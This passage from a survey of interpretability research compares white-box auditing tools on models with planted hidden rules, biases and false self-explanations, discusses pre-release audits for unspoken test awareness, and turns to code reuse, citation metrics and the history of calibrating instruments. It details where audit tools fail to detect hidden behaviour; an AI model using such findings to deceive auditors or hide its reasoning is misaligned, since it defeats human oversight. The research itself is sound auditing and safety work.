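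None of the three tools measurably improved predictions. On 1,294 questions about Gemma 3 27B, adding a tool changed the area under the curve (AUC) by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for predictors from OpenAI and Google. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not improve the results.

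The predictor did use the tools' output, which sometimes corrected an answer, for example by revealing a memorised association, but about as often misled the predictor or left out what mattered. This is probably because the output rarely described causes. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the concept that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but for edits that changed the behaviour, they stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. An agent investigating a planted behaviour can look for a concept that is active where it shouldn't be, whereas in the misread function the parameter names are already visible and the predictor has to work out whether they matter.

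This result has two limits. The agent could read activations but not change them, so it could not use steering or activation patching. Karvonen and colleagues ruled these out because changing the model comes close to running the experiment whose result the agent is supposed to predict. But researchers normally establish causes by intervening, so the test leaves out the white-box tools best suited to the question. The task is also a proxy, since anyone who can edit the prompt can find the answer directly, whereas auditors use interpretability mostly when no such edit is available. The researchers kept only behaviours with a concrete cause in the prompt, and a capable model may be able to infer many of those causes from the text.

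Defenders of NLAs could also object that these tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, and that CHIVE supplies the hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues anticipate this objection. They took four cases in which an NLA had helped to explain a behaviour, including the Russian reply to an English message and the ignored calculator result, and described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models. In every case, the published explanation was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time, and usually much more often. This is a fair challenge to the value of NLAs for suggesting hypotheses, but four cases are few, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. The test also didn't examine whether NLAs help to find behaviours that nobody has noticed yet.

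### Pando: hidden rules and misleading explanations

A white-box tool can also look useless because the target reveals the answer in conversation, or useful because the researchers didn't question the target properly. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by deciding in advance how well each model would explain itself. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten attributes like price, colour and mileage. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the attributes. A third of the models learned to explain the true rule, a third to give a false explanation based on other attributes, and a third learned no explanation.

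An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one tool's output for the same ten cases. It proposed a rule, which a second language model used to predict the model's decisions in 90 new cases. The table gives the share of correct predictions. Most of the 90% confidence intervals extend a little over 2 percentage points either way.

| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
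|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model directly worked best when its answers were true, but was worse than using no tool when they were false. The only white-box tools that reliably helped were the gradient, which is essentially a saliency map for text, and relevance patching, which modifies how gradients pass backwards through the network. The gradient, the oldest idea in the table, thus did better than SAEs and the tools derived from them. When Zhong and colleagues scored only whether the agent had named the right attributes, relevance patching had a larger advantage, with an F1 score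 (which counts both missed and wrongly named attributes) of 78.4 out of 100, compared with 61.6 for no tool.

They also examined what explained the variation in each tool's scores. For relevance patching, whether an attribute belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation, beyond what the attribute's name and value explained. For the logit lens, it explained about 2%, and nearly half the variation depended on which attribute was being scored. The logit lens mostly showed that the model was reading about a car's colour, for example, whether or not the colour affected the decision. CHIVE's tools had a similar weakness, as they showed what was present but not what made a difference.

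Pando uses a small model and artificial rules, and the agent can't choose its own test cases. Some tools may also have done worse because of their output format. Zhong and colleagues filtered and cut the circuit-tracing output to about 200,000 tokens to fit the agent's context window, but that is still a lot to read for a rule with at most four attributes.

### The test models may be damaged

All of these planted behaviours come from fine-tuning, which can harm a model in other ways. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) checked 80 of Pando's models. The models scored only 85.7% as high as the original model on chat quality, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original's. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same rules with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, most of the damage disappeared. The logit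 lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Pando may therefore understate how well the logit lens works on undamaged models, though the evidence is only a correlation.

AuditBench had a similar problem at first. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some targets, after replying, also wrote the user's next message. They traced this to the KTO data, where on average 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

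Wang and colleagues also built their own test, using 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned a bias about patients' gender, age or race, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. An agent was given ten biased answers and had 15 turns to identify the bias. It could question the model or request a white-box tool, which used up two turns. Honesty steering, the Jacobian lens and SAE features all helped the agent find the racial bias. For the age bias, steering lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Honesty steering was the worst tool in AuditBench, so its success with racial bias suggests that we can't safely assume any tool that helps find one kind of hidden behaviour will help find another.

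The tools also don't always work better on a healthier model. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models with better chat quality.

### What happens with several tools at once

AuditBench, CHIVE and the main comparison in Pando each add a single tool to what the agent already has. They measure its marginal value, which is useful to someone choosing one tool but can't show whether tools combine. A result from Pando helps to explain why. Let $Z$ be everything the agent can learn without a white-box tool, $Y$ the decision it has to predict, and $W$ the tool's output. Zhong and colleagues prove that the best possible accuracy can rise by at most

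$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid Z)},$$

where $I(Y; W \mid Z)$ is the information that $W$ gives about $Y$ beyond what $Z$ already gives. A gain of 5 points therefore requires at least 0.005 units (nats) of new information. For two tools, the standard chain rule of information theory splits that information into two parts:

$$I(Y; W_1, W_2 \mid Z) = I(Y; W_1 \mid Z) + I(Y; W_2 \mid Z, W_1).$$

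The last term is how much the second tool adds once the agent has the first, which can't be determined from the second tool's score on its own. A good tool can add almost nothing. Activation oracles, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each exposed the bias against AI regulation in at least 14 of 16 runs, so an agent with all three could hardly do better on that model than an agent with one. The gain can also be large when the second tool seems useless alone. For example, knowing that a rule has a cut-off at 30 is little help until another tool shows that the rule concerns mileage.

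AuditBench's results with Petri suggest that agents can fail to combine complementary information from their tools. Agents that had Petri transcripts and could also chat found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone, so they missed much of what chat alone would have found. Separate agents with one tool each might avoid this if another agent pooled their reports, but AuditBench doesn't include that condition.

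The closest thing to a test of several tools is an experiment at the end of the Pando paper. Zhong and colleagues asked a coding agent, Claude Code, to improve an interpretability agent that started with both the gradient and the model's own explanation. Over about 25 hours and 78 experiments, Claude Code added relevance patching, automatically generated candidate rules, and prompts that made the interpretability agent check its work. It also tried SAE features, attention weights and hidden states, but discarded them. The final version predicted 82.7% of decisions correctly on the car task, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone, and its advantage on other tasks was a little smaller. These gains are mostly within the margin of error. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of extra tools from that of better prompts and rule-checking, so it is weak evidence that combining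 tools helps.

Researchers rarely test two tools both separately and together, perhaps partly because it takes so many runs. AuditBench has twelve tools besides chat, which make 66 pairs, and testing every pair as thoroughly as the single tools would take more than 59,000 runs. A few well-chosen pairs would be enough to start with. Activation oracles and scaffolded prompting are an obvious choice, because an agent can use an oracle to form a guess about the target's behavior and the prompts to check it. Cunningham and colleagues' probe and text classifier worked better together because they made different mistakes, which is some reason to expect gains from pairing a tool that reads activations with one that reads text.

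### Tools in audits before release

Developers already use several tools in the audits they describe in system cards, the safety reports published with new models. Karvonen and colleagues point to Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). In those audits, interpretability tools helped auditors check whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so, reasoned about how someone would grade its answer, or had negative emotions it did not express. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is an example. Ordinary tests can show what the model does in such cases but not whether it had the unspoken thought or emotion.

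These audits have no known correct answers to check against, so nobody can calculate how much a tool helps, and the cards mostly include caveats about how far to trust the results. The auditors also tend to start out suspecting that a model may recognise tests, and they use the tool to look for supporting evidence.

Agreement between tools is then the main check available, and it is more useful when the tools can fail in different ways. An activation oracle and an NLA could both mistake a model's sense that a prompt looks artificial for a suspicion of being tested, an error Šekrst and Geld describe, so their agreement would add little. Editing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes is a more independent check, although the edit could also change other things the model responds to.

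## How much of each other's work do researchers reuse?

Even if agents gain little from having several tools at once, researchers may save a lot of work by building on each other's published research. They might take an idea from an earlier paper, import its code, or load a dictionary that someone else trained, and each kind of reuse leaves different evidence.

Citations show that a researcher knew about earlier work, but not whether they used it, compared against it or mentioned it in passing. Measures of code reuse, such as the number of projects that import a library, are better evidence of use but miss borrowed ideas. For example, the central formula of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients comes from work on saliency maps and fits in a few lines, so implementing it requires none of that work's code. Reliance on released files, such as trained dictionaries, is the closest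 measure of strict dependence, but it misses private files, including the dictionaries Anthropic trained for Claude.

No published bibliometric study seems to have used any of these measures to assess how much interpretability research builds on earlier work, so the evidence has to come from the tools and repositories themselves and from researchers' accounts of the field.

### What a citation index would measure

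The best-known candidate for such a study is the disruption index. Funk and Owen-Smith created it in 2017 to distinguish patents that make earlier technology obsolete from patents that reinforce it, and Wu and colleagues first applied it to papers in 2019. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, review its properties. For a given paper, the index is

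$$CD = \frac{a-b}{a+b+c},$$

where $a$ counts later papers that cite it but none of its references, $b$ counts those that cite both it and at least one of its references, and $c$ counts those that cite only the references. The index runs from −1, where everyone who cites the paper also cites its predecessors, to 1, where nobody cites the predecessors any more.

Consider a paper that introduces transcoders and cites several papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). All the numbers in this table are invented.

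| Situation | a | b | c | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 90 | 280 | −0.15 |
| 600 more papers cite only the SAE work | 30 | 90 | 880 | −0.06 |
| The transcoder paper also cites the paper that introduced GPT-2 | 10 | 110 | 9,880 | −0.01 |
| The database has lost the transcoder paper's references | 120 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the starting case, most papers that cite the transcoder paper also cite SAE work, so the index is negative and the paper counts as building on its predecessors. In the second row, SAEs have become more popular, which makes the transcoder paper look less consolidating even though nobody has changed how they cite it. Leibel and Bornmann call this an inconsistency, because $c$ was meant to make a paper look less disruptive but has the opposite effect when the index is negative.

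The third row shows how strongly the other papers in the reference list can affect the index. Thousands of papers cite GPT-2 for reasons unrelated to transcoders, and the index counts them all. Some variants reduce this problem by counting a later paper in $b$ only if it cites several of the references. Leibel and Bornmann report that one of these variants agrees better with other evidence of disruption than the original index.

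Missing references, as in the last row, have already caused trouble. In 2023, Park and colleagues reported that science and technology had become steadily less disruptive, based on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to database entries with no recorded references, although most of the original documents did have them. These entries automatically score 1 on the disruption index if anyone cites them, and they became rarer over time. According to *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), the index also drifts downwards as the literature grows, because its numerator is bounded and its denominator isn't. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) deals with both problems by leaving out papers without references and ranking each paper against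 others from the same year.

Even with perfect data, a negative index would not show that transcoders built on SAEs. The 90 papers that cite both might use them together, or they might cite SAEs only to explain why they switched to transcoders. Disruption and consolidation are also opposite ends of the index, so a tool can't score highly on both even if it replaces one predecessor and builds on another. It is also unclear how the index behaves for papers about methods. Leibel and Bornmann describe one study in which new methods were associated with higher disruption scores, and another in which researchers' own ratings of their methodological originality were not.

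Most interpretability research is also too recent for a five-year citation count. Researchers often use that window, as *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) does. Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder paper, for example, will not have five years of citations until 2029.

### Incomplete databases

The calculation is easy. *Dimensions* (2023) does it with a short query on a commercial database of publications. Finding the relevant papers is harder, because databases miss much of the field. *Unboxing the Black Box* searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 24 papers. Broader sources returned irrelevant papers on mechanisms in other sciences.

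A database may contain the right papers but miss citations between them. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey of a different area of AI, compared several ways of finding citations among the 181 works it covers. Extracting the reference lists from the PDFs and adding citations from other sources gave 999 citations. Semantic Scholar had 809 of them and OpenAlex only 109, so a researcher who relied on OpenAlex would have concluded that these works hardly cite each other.

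The error would probably be worse in interpretability, because so much of the work appears on blogs. *Mechanist* (2026) assembles a graph of about 13,000 interpretability papers and blog posts as a resource for an AI research system. The graph draws mainly on a collection based on OpenAlex and adds some blogs that academic databases don't index. It would be a good starting list for a citation study, but anyone running one would still need to extract the references from the documents.

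### Shared software and released dictionaries

Use of shared infrastructure is easier to see. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, originally developed by Neel Nanda, as a key practical tool for circuit analysis. Ordinary machine learning software is designed for training models, whereas TransformerLens lets a researcher attach small functions, called hooks, to points inside a model and use them to save, change or replace activations while the model runs. Activation patching then takes a few lines of code.

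Several other resources rely on this one or do a neighbouring job.

| Resource | What it provides | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Access to activations through hooks | Released model weights |
| nnsight | Similar access, using the model's original code | Released model weights |
| SAELens | Code to train and load SAEs | TransformerLens |
| Gemma Scope | Trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 | Gemma 2 |
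| Gemma Scope 2 | Trained SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 | Gemma 3 |
| circuit-tracer | Attribution graphs for open models | Released transcoders; originally TransformerLens |
| Neuronpedia | Online displays of features and graphs | Released dictionaries |

The open circuit-tracing library is probably the best example of researchers depending on each other's work. Someone who uses it to build an attribution graph for Gemma 2 loads the model, transcoders that Google DeepMind trained, and code for reading activations, then views the graph in an interface that Neuronpedia hosts. Building all of this from scratch would take a small team months. A citation count might miss most of this reuse, because a researcher may cite only the paper that introduced attribution graphs.

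Download counts for these libraries would be hard to interpret. Automated tests may download a package again after each code change, while a company may download it once and share it among its staff. Counting the public projects that declare a library as a dependency would be more useful, and counting the papers that load a particular dictionary would be more useful still.

Released dictionaries also influence which models people study. AxBench took its SAE features from Gemma Scope and their labels from Neuronpedia. Kantamneni and colleagues also used Gemma Scope, and so did Arad and colleagues when they argued that AxBench had chosen the wrong features. Because all three used the same dictionaries, researchers could tell that the choice of features explained part of the disagreement. But Gemma Scope was built for Gemma 2, which dates from mid-2024. Researchers who want to study a newer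 model have to do without these dictionaries or train new ones, so some of the field's results may describe Gemma 2 better than they describe language models in general.

### Why each model needs a new dictionary

A dictionary consists of directions in one model's activation space, and those directions don't represent the same features in another model. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and model A represents French text by the first coordinate and refusal by the second. Model B learned the same two features from a different random starting point, with the coordinates swapped. On a French text, model B's activation is (0, 4). A dictionary trained on model A would decode this as no French and a refusal feature with strength 4. Real models usually differ in the number of dimensions as well, in which case the dictionary can't be applied at all.

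The training code carries over, but the settings often need adjusting, as *DifFRACT* found with image generators. Researchers also must relabel the features, since feature 5,000 in the new dictionary is unrelated to feature 5,000 in the old one.

The cost of training depends on the tool. At $2 per hour on an H100 chip, Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for one cross-layer transcoder comes to about $7,600, and the reinforcement learning for the natural-language autoencoder (NLA) on Gemma 3 27B comes to about $1,150. Neither sum includes failed runs, the storage of activations or researchers' time. A company can easily afford this for each new model, but a doctoral student may not be able to. Outsiders can't train a dictionary for a closed model because they can't access its activations.

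Released dictionaries also lag behind the models they are trained on. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and its dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2, in December. Until then, anyone who needed dictionaries had to train their own or keep working on Gemma 2.

An NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model, so a group that studies many variants of one model, as in AuditBench, can reuse the same NLA. This helps much less when a developer trains a new model from scratch.

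### Which findings carry over

Findings about a model may last longer than the files researchers used to obtain them. If they did not, researchers would have to pick a few important models and, as Chris Olah's group put it in 2020, hope that those models stop changing every year. Sean Trott, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit and suggests five ways in which they could correspond. Their components might:

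- perform the same function;
- appear at the same stage of training;
- occupy similar layers;
- connect to other components in the same way;
- correspond to similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Induction heads do well by this standard. These are attention heads that, if "Aunt Sally" has already appeared in a text, copy "Sally" when "Aunt" appears again. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes. They form at similar points in training, tend to sit at similar relative depths, and work with another head that attends to the previous token. Trott thinks it helps that induction heads work directly with sequences of tokens, which language models are trained to predict. Trott also thinks it helps that researchers did not start with a human concept and then look for it in the model.

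To test the idea, Trott studied a simpler component, heads that attend to the previous token. He used four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, with nine versions of each that differed only in random seed. In all of them, strong attention to the previous token emerged after around a thousand training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the strongest such head in every model explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, the heads emerged slightly earlier and became stronger. Their location varied much more. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, they appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

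As Trott acknowledges, this is about the easiest test possible, because the models share their training data and nearly all of their design, and the component is very simple. He also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the model's predictions. Still, the result helps explain why findings stay useful longer than files. The finding that heads that attend to the previous token form after about two billion tokens held across all 36 models, but a researcher who had saved a list of the heads' positions in one model could not have used it in the others. A dictionary is even more specific, because it records exact directions.

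### Can other researchers run the published code?

Reuse also requires code that works. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reruns interpretability research and grades it against a checklist. It checks whether the code runs, whether a fresh attempt gives the same results and whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. They tested it on 30 projects in February 2026 and found that over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure.

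That figure can't be read as a failure rate for published interpretability research, because only 10 of the 30 projects were repositories that human researchers had released with papers. AI agents had produced the other 20, which were 10 attempts to replicate known results and 10 answers to open questions. The standard was also strict, since the checking agent examined each project three times and a single failure in any run counted. A project could fail on reproducibility for repetitive code, a check on which the agent and human experts usually disagreed.

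The ten human repositories passed 78.9% of the checks on average, slightly more than the agents' projects. Some of their failures would stop a reader from building on the work. A repository for a method of erasing concepts from models lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments, one of which tested whether the erasure withstood attacks. Another, on how models keep track of what characters in a story believe, contained a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket. A programmer could fix the bracket in a minute but would have to rewrite the missing experiments from the paper's description.

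All the failures to generalize also came from the human repositories, even though the test required only one successful example. Bai and colleagues think this is partly because the repositories' demonstration code was written for particular model architectures. Three of the paper's authors served as the human experts and needed an average of 3.35 hours to evaluate each repository, far less than it would take to redo the research.

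Ten repositories are too few for a reliable estimate, and larger samples are hard to find. Sawant and Krejčí recorded whether each method in their July 2026 review had an open implementation, but they published no counts. As a rough comparison from software engineering, Cusati and Brown (2026), in *From Papers to Progress*, cite an attempt to run 131 research tools from two of the field's major conferences. After thousands of hours, the replicators got 76 (58%) working. Interpretability researchers may do better because so many use the same few libraries, although an update to a shared library can break many old projects at once.

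Cusati and Brown also point to incentives. They drew on a survey of 280 software engineering researchers, some of whom complained that nobody maintains published code and that their field rewards new techniques over replication. The incentives are probably similar for anyone who maintains an interpretability library for other people's papers, since that work rarely produces a paper of its own.

### Two communities that worked apart

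Researchers can also fail to reuse work because they don't know it exists. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that this happened on a large scale when mechanistic interpretability researchers turned to language models. Specialists in natural language processing had studied the insides of these models since about 2016. They had held a popular annual workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and their main conference added an interpretability track in 2020. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field, or outside machine learning altogether, because they worried about the dangers of advanced AI.

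The two groups published in different places. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their work on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some of them opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous systems. Many language specialists were therefore unaware of the new work, and the mechanistic researchers may have taken their silence for lack of interest. Popular guides for newcomers often began their literature coverage in 2021 or 2022, so the divide persisted among the next group of researchers.

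Saphra and Wiegreffe give several examples of work that was less new than it seemed. Language researchers had been studying sparse representations since at least 2018, years before SAEs became popular. Neel Nanda's guide to the field credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. And when researchers proposed in 2024 that SAE features should be tested by intervening on the model, they repeated an earlier debate about probes.

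Little work was wasted in the case of activation patching, because the method reached the mechanistic community even though the wrong paper got the credit. Overlooking the earlier debate over probes may have done more harm. Hewitt and Liang argued for proper baselines in 2019, six years before Kantamneni and colleagues exposed the weak baseline behind one apparent success of SAE probes. If more researchers had known about the earlier debate, they might have found this problem sooner.

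The evidence for the divide is mostly examples and public complaints, many of them from social media, and complaints about missing citations are common in any fast-growing field. Saphra and Wiegreffe also acknowledge that the newcomers brought new ideas. For instance, earlier studies had described individual attention heads, while research on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe see signs that the groups are coming together, such as shared speakers at meetings and more mechanistic papers at academic conferences, but they don't measure how far this has gone.

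The divide would also distort the disruption index. If the imaginary transcoder paper had been written by people who had never heard of SAEs, it would not cite any SAE work. The 90 later papers that cite both it and SAE work would move from $b$ to $a$, unless they cited something else in the transcoder paper's reference list. The paper would then look highly disruptive because its authors had not read the literature.

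### The study that is missing

A better study would start from a list like *Mechanist*'s, with blogs included, and extract references from the full texts. It would label each document by the tool it concerns and its authors' community, then use a method from *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* to test whether documents mainly cite others with the same label. A tool with many papers would attract many citations even if people cited at random, so the study would need to compare its result with random citation among the documents available at the time.

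To measure reuse, researchers would have to read a sample of the citations between interpretability papers and record what each one is for. Loading another group's dictionary would count as dependence, adapting its loss function as inheritance, and reporting better results than that group's as possible replacement. Researchers could also collect links to code and trained files automatically from public repositories and add them to the citation graph. If tools build on one another, a growing share of new papers should use older tools as components, including tools from other families. If new methods mostly displace old ones, most links to a tool should be comparisons, and its use as a component should fall soon after a rival appears.

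Neither pattern would show how much effort reuse saves. The release of Gemma Scope could help measure this, because it gave researchers free dictionaries for Gemma 2 but not for similar open models from other companies. A study could compare how much SAE research each model attracted before and after the release, and how much of it came from groups that couldn't afford to train their own dictionaries. The comparison would be fairly clean, because Google chose Gemma 2 as its own model and not because outside researchers already preferred it. But Gemma 2 had been public for only about a month when the dictionaries appeared, so there is little earlier research to compare with. Gemma 3 would be a better test, because it was public for nine months before it got a similar release.

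## How do research methods become trusted instruments?

Someone who loads a released dictionary rarely checks its features first, just as someone with a fever rarely checks the thermometer. But people can trust thermometers because scientists spent nearly two centuries working out what they ought to read. Part of that work was calibration, which means checking an instrument against something already known. Another part was standardisation, the agreement on shared units, reference samples and procedures. A third process is black-boxing, by which a disputed device becomes one that people use without looking inside. (The term comes from the sociology of science and has nothing to do with black-box tools.)

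### How thermometers earned their readings

Early thermometers had no common scale. *Seventeenth Century Developments* describes how Robert Hooke showed the Royal Society several of them in October 1663, and the Society decided to keep one as its standard and adjust the others to match. This only works for people with access to the original. A better standard is a fixed point that anyone can reproduce, such as the boiling point of water.

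The boiling point of water was hard to fix. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) retells the story from *Inventing Temperature*, a 2004 book by the philosopher Hasok Chang. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point. Differences in air pressure explained some of this. But after the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. The reliable fixed point that scientists eventually got depended on procedure as much as on the water itself, because they had to measure the steam instead of the water, in a suitable vessel and at a set pressure.

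Thermometers that agree at fixed points can still disagree at temperatures in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, lists three thermometers that agree at 0°C and 100°C. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. To choose among them, a scientist needs to know how each liquid expands with temperature, but finding out seems to require a thermometer that already works. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We want to measure a quantity $X$ but can only observe $Y$, so we need a law $X = f(Y)$, and we can't test $f$ without knowing $X$.

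De Luc tried to calculate $X$ by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts. On his scale, which had 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water, one mixture should have been at 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were really warmer than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Pierre-Simon Laplace argued for air thermometers instead, using a theory in which heat is a fluid called caloric. All these arguments relied on theories at least as doubtful as the thermometers.

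In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault found a test for thermometers that needed hardly any theory. If a type of thermometer measures temperature, thermometers of that type should at least agree with each other. He built several of one type, changed a detail that shouldn't matter, put them in the same conditions and compared the readings. Mercury thermometers failed the test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5°C and one made with another kind read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C.

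Regnault's test assumes only that an object can't have two temperatures at once. Passing it doesn't prove that a type of thermometer is right. If several types had each passed but disagreed with one another, he would have had no way to choose between them.

Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air apparatus, although he had just discredited them at high temperatures. According to NYU, Chang considers this acceptable because the mercury thermometers measured only a small amount of air in thin tubes, at temperatures where their errors were slight, and because Regnault judged the apparatus by whether its final readings agreed. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration: scientists use an imperfect instrument to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a later paper that cites Regnault, accepts mercury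 thermometers again, provided they have been compared with an air thermometer. Thermometers compounded in the strong sense, because scientists used each generation both to improve the next and to correct the last.

### Regnault's test for interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers have one advantage over Regnault. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out, they can observe a network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly. But they can't observe features and have to posit them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. Activations correspond to the height of the mercury, features to the temperature, and the assumption that features are directions to $f$.

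Researchers can check some probes against labels that don't come from the model's activations. A probe for French is easy to check because a researcher can tell whether a text is in French by reading it. Nobody has such labels for whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested.

Regnault's test works in both cases because it needs no labels. For a sparse autoencoder, the detail that shouldn't matter is the random seed. Changing the seed changes many of the features, so individual features fail the test much as mercury thermometers did. The subspaces they occupy seem to be more stable, and researchers could reasonably limit their claims to those. Labels based on a neuron's top examples also fail, since the labels for BERT's neurons changed with the source of the text. Activation oracles do badly when a researcher rewords the question.

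A tool can also give consistent results for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The logit lens isn't trained, so it has no random seed to vary and gives the same list of tokens every time. Ten probes could agree perfectly because they all detect question marks, which might have happened to Smith and colleagues if they had not cleaned their data. The agreement among Regnault's air thermometers left a similar doubt, since air might have expanded unevenly in all of them.

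### The experimenters' regress

Calibration becomes much harder when scientists disagree about whether the thing they want to measure exists. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that a large aluminium bar in his laboratory was picking up gravitational waves about seven times a day. Other physicists were sceptical, partly because so much radiation would soon have used up the universe's energy. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing. But Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

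The sociologist Harry Collins began following this dispute in 1972 and looks back on it in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018). Running a detector takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign that someone has run it properly is that it gives the right result. But the experiment is supposed to settle whether the right result is "waves" or "no waves". Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. When he asked physicists how they decided whom to believe, they mentioned things like a scientist's personality, nationality and record of past failures. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a handout on Collins's work, Feiten makes the fair objection that people may use such criteria even when scientific ones exist.

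Weber's critics tried to break the circle by calibration. They gave their bars small electrostatic pulses of known strength, persuaded Weber to do the same, and showed that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. But an electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of a bar, while a gravitational wave acts on all of it. One researcher rejected the comparison for this reason and tried to calibrate a bar with the changing gravity of a small rotating bar. According to a Cardiff University page about Collins's research, Weber could have held out longer if he had refused the electrostatic test. The calibration helped settle the dispute only because nearly everyone agreed that an electrostatic pulse was enough like a gravitational wave.

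Physicists eventually escaped this circle. In September 2015, two huge interferometers recorded a signal that Collins himself accepted within days. Physicists can now judge a new detector by whether it finds gravitational waves, which nobody could do in 1972. Collins remains committed, as a matter of method, to explaining this change without appealing to the waves being real, but one can accept his account of the dispute without adopting that method.

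The same regress occurs in interpretability. Suppose the output of a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes a hidden goal in a model, but a probe detects no sign of one. Which tool is wrong depends on whether the goal exists, and researchers need a tool they already trust to find that out. They can avoid this problem by testing the tools on behaviours they have planted in a model. But planted behaviours are stand-ins, as Weber's electrostatic pulses were, and a goal that arises in ordinary training may act on a model differently from one that researchers put there.

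### What microscopes add

Microscopists once had the same trouble. The anatomist Xavier Bichat banned microscopes from his laboratory in 1800, and the philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, thinks he was right to, because the lenses of the time mostly produced artefacts. As late as the 1860s, researchers were still arguing about whether certain globules, which in fact came from the instrument, were part of living tissue. Microscopes are now trustworthy, and Hacking's explanation of how this happened serves as a reply to Collins.

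Hacking's main example is a set of small dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. His colleague Richard Skaer suspected that the dots were artefacts. He mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, then photographed the same squares with an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same places, and Skaer changed his mind in about five minutes. One microscope passes electrons through the specimen and the other makes it glow, so it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern.

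Microscopists also interfere with what they see. If someone pushes a glass needle into part of a cell and watches the fluid come out there, it is hard to doubt that the part exists. The grid is a further check because manufacturers draw it large, with its letters, and shrink it photographically, so everyone knows what a microscope should show.

Biologists did not need a correct theory of the microscope to trust it. In 1873 Ernst Abbe showed that microscopes form images by diffraction, which overturned the accepted explanation, but biologists went on believing most of what they had already seen with them. This is encouraging for interpretability, where there is still little theory of why the tools work.

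*Experiment in Physics* (1998), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agrees with Hacking but finds his answer incomplete, because sometimes only one kind of instrument exists or nobody can intervene. It adds several strategies. For example, a new spectrometer should reproduce the known spectrum of hydrogen, and if a chemist dissolves a sample in oil, the oil's spectrum should also appear. The sanity checks for saliency maps follow similar reasoning.

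### Are probes, SAEs and steering independent?

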